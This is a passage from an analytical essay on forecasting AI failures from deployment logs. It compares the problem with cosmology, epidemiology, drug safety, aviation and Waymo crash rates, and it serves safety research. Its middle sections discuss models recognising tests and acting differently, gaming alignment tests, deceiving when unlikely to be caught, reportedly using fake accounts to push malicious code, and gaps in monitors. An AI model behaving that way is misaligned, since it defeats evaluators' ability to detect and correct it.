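where D_M′ is the rate at which distance increases with redshift. The answer has to be the same at every redshift. In a flat universe it is zero, because D_M′ is then exactly c/H. If measurements gave 0 at a redshift of 0.5 and 0.2 at a redshift of 1, and the errors were small, the principle would be in trouble. Ferreira and colleagues describe its verification as a topic of continuing research.

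AI failure rates seem much less stable on a comparable test. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from each model to the next. The median category's rate varied more within one deployment than between adjacent deployments, but the largest changes came between models.

Chance may account for some of the weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations from a little over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if evenly spread. At 5 per 100,000 turns, self-harm content would then appear once or twice in a typical week and not at all in one week in four. The system prompt also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate what users did.

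Even a real change in a model's failure rate needn't mean that the equivalent of a physical law has changed. The universe's expansion rate has also changed a great deal, and cosmologists can follow it because the equation stayed the same. A model's failure rate depends on what people ask and on how likely the model is to fail at each request. As long as the developer doesn't change the model, its instructions or its tools, the likelihood of failure at each request is fixed, because the same program is running. We have better grounds for believing this than for believing the cosmological principle. What people ask changes all the time, but the logs record it.

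A new release replaces the model, and nobody has an equation that predicts how the new model's failures will differ from the old one's. OpenAI instead measures the change by running the new model on old conversations. The condition of stable laws therefore holds fairly well within one release but fails between releases, when developers most need a forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

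### Does the system react to being watched?

Astronomers cannot affect a galaxy whose light is already on its way, but an AI model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Share of transcripts | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
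| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning considers how the model is overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

For the first row, a separate run of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seem to have involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

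These figures show that the tests are recognisable, but not that GPT-5.2 recognised them while it was working. In a test based on the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, every transcript was identified as a test in the separate run, yet the model's original reasoning never mentioned one. More than nine tenths of the mentions counted in the 26.8% figure came from a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations. A model might also notice a test without writing that down.

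Noticing a test and behaving differently because of it are separate things too. Williams and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and rate, from 0 to 4, how strongly any stated awareness had influenced the decision. The average was 1.14 in tests for scheming, 0.05 in tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), and 0.0006 in real conversations. These are a reader's judgements about causes. To measure the effect directly, an evaluator would keep the task the same, add or remove the clues, and estimate

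P(failure | do(clues)) − P(failure | do(no clues)).

Without that experiment, good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in AISI's evaluation. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models had been trained better or because they were aware of being tested.

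Evaluation awareness mainly distorts forecasts that come from tests, and it affects logs of ordinary use much less. GPT-5.2 classified about 95% of real conversations as real. Even if it behaved unusually well with a user it mistook for a tester, the log would still accurately record what that user received. Replayed conversations seem to avoid most of the distortion, because GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests about as often as it classified replayed ones as tests. A model better at detecting tests might tell the two apart.

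Even if the model does not react to logs, however, developers do. After measuring a failure, they usually train the next model to avoid it, whereas galaxies don't change in response to a catalogue. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. If developers trained models against whatever their monitors flagged in deployment, the logs could become misleading in the same way, because flagged failures would become rarer while those the monitors can't detect would remain.

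### Is there a theory linking common behaviour to rare behaviour?

To predict a catastrophe from a log that contains only other failures, evaluators would need something like the theory that predicts the heaviest galaxy clusters. They have a few parts of such a theory. Jones and colleagues found a roughly straight line in the tail of elicitation probabilities, but nobody has explained why the tail should be straight, and forecasts that relied on it were too low on real toxic prompts. Evaluators also have causal knowledge about particular hazards, such as a test suite that shares a database with a live website.

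Anthropic's risk report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. A model with bad aims in nearly every situation would probably show some sign of them in ordinary work, so ordinary transcripts would be good evidence. If the bad aims appeared only in unusual circumstances, a billion ordinary transcripts might contain no sign of them. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It argues only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

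We lack a rule for deciding which small failures share a cause with large ones, and for predicting how that cause behaves as a model becomes more capable and gets more freedom. Imagine two models that each make false statements about their tools in 200 of every 100,000 turns. One does this because it loses track of long outputs, and the other because it deceives people whenever it is unlikely to be caught. Their logs could look alike, but giving the second model control of a company's servers would be much more dangerous. A theory would have to let us work out which model we had, or at least what else to measure.

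### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's risk report tries to argue from incomplete evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, partly on the grounds that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This inference depends on some stability between models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

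Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

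Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. In a later review with much more access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR also found that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

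The doubt about detection matters because finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was likely to find a problem if one existed. Finding nothing is some evidence of absence whenever the search had a real chance of success, so the maxim AI Frontiers repeats, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is a little too strong. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and uses a search that never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if the search catches misaligned models 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if it catches them 30% of the time.

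Anthropic's monitoring has had gaps. Its first scan for break-ins during security tests missed one of the four incidents that Anthropic later reported. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the models are too weak to carry out a catastrophe, avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on the models' aims. But it holds only while the models stay weak, and Cotra writes that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months.

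### Sciences that study changing populations

Perhaps cosmology is the wrong science to copy. Epidemiologists, drug regulators, air-accident investigators and road-safety researchers all study things that change and people who react, and, like cosmologists, they can't do many of the experiments they want to run.

Epidemiologists also found a way to work without a theory, establishing that smoking causes lung cancer when they had none that could have predicted the death rate. Critics suggested that some hidden trait might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, a trait that explains all of the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. No plausible trait differed that much between the two groups. An analyst can apply the same test to a log. In the earlier invented example, long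 conversations failed more than five times as often as short ones, so any factor that fully explained the gap had to be more than five times as common in long conversations. Hard tasks were nine times as common in long conversations, so they could explain the gap.

Drug trials miss rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver damage can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. After approval, regulators therefore collect reports from doctors and patients and compare proportions. If liver damage makes up 4% of the reports about a new drug but 1% of those about other drugs, the ratio is 4 and regulators should investigate. The ratio doesn't give the rate of liver damage, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. An AI company could still use this method on complaints about a new model, as long as it watched for the effects of publicity.

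Surveillance works less well when there is nothing to check its results against. Abraham and colleagues, who borrowed a public-health framework for AI incidents, also applied it to deepfakes. They found one lasting change, in March 2022, when their measure of risk rose and then stayed 0.43 standard deviations above its earlier level for 43 months. They concluded that even a sound estimate achieves little unless institutions can act on it.

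After an aviation accident, investigators recover the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened and publish the cause. Regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of that type. Pilots can report near misses confidentially. Investigators can learn a lot from one accident this way, so the approach suits AI incidents better than any method that needs thousands of cases.

| Field | What evaluators could borrow | Advantage that evaluators lack |
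|---|---|---|
| Cosmology | Measuring what a search misses, blinding, simulated data | Laws that hold for every object |
| Epidemiology | Testing for hidden causes without an experiment | Human biology changes slowly |
| Drug safety | Finding unexpected harms in voluntary reports | A drug's ingredients stay the same |
| Aviation | Detailed investigation of single accidents | A design stays in service for decades |
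| Driverless cars | Rates per mile against a human benchmark | A natural unit of use and compulsory crash reports |

These fields seem better guides than cosmology for most work on known failures, though the things they study rarely behave differently in tests. One exception was Volkswagen's engine software, which detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers exposed this by measuring cars' emissions on the road. Driverless cars are the closest comparison with AI models in other ways, because their software changes often and the people around them react to them.

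### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
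| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Most of the work goes into making the human injury rate comparable to Waymo's. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that last correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

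The choice of human benchmark matters more. Human injury-crash rates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates stay between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The reduction is larger in San Francisco mostly because human drivers crash more often there.

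Outsiders can check the results, because companies must report these crashes to a federal regulator and Waymo publishes its data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, counted 64 crashes that met its own definition of serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). But Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

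Waymo has the same trouble with new releases as AI developers do. It pools crashes from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few to analyse. Waymo had reported 82% fewer injury crashes after 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's claim that performance held up as the cars moved into more complex surroundings. But each figure includes all the earlier miles, so if the reduction had slipped to 75% over the latest 51 million miles, the overall figure would have dropped only to about 81%.

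Waymo therefore also relies on simulation to judge a new version. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers can change the software much faster than cars can collect enough miles to test it. The simulator has faults much like those in OpenAI's replays. For example, a simulated car may sit behind a stopped taxi when a real driver would go around it, and human reviewers have to throw out such cases.

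Waymo's rates for the rarest crashes remain uncertain even after 271 million miles. Its website reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none. At the local human rate, there would have been about 1.9 such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove there, so a driver no safer than average would have had about a 15% chance of having none. The evidence is strong for all five areas combined, where Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes and human drivers would have had 58. Waymo says it still has too few miles to analyse deaths separately.

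Waymo's figures also show the risk of inferring rare events from common ones. Human drivers have about 57 serious crashes for every 1,000 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, three times the actual number. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance, although a few cases may be missing because Waymo could not get the police report in time. The prediction was too high here, but the same reasoning could produce one that is too low for a different kind of driver or an AI agent.

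An AI company that wanted to publish figures like Waymo's would first have to choose a unit. A mile of driving is easy to count and means much the same in every car, but an agent's session can be one harmless question or a week of work on a company's servers. Commands that can delete data might be a better unit for some failures. The company would then need a human benchmark, but few employers record how often their engineers wipe a database.
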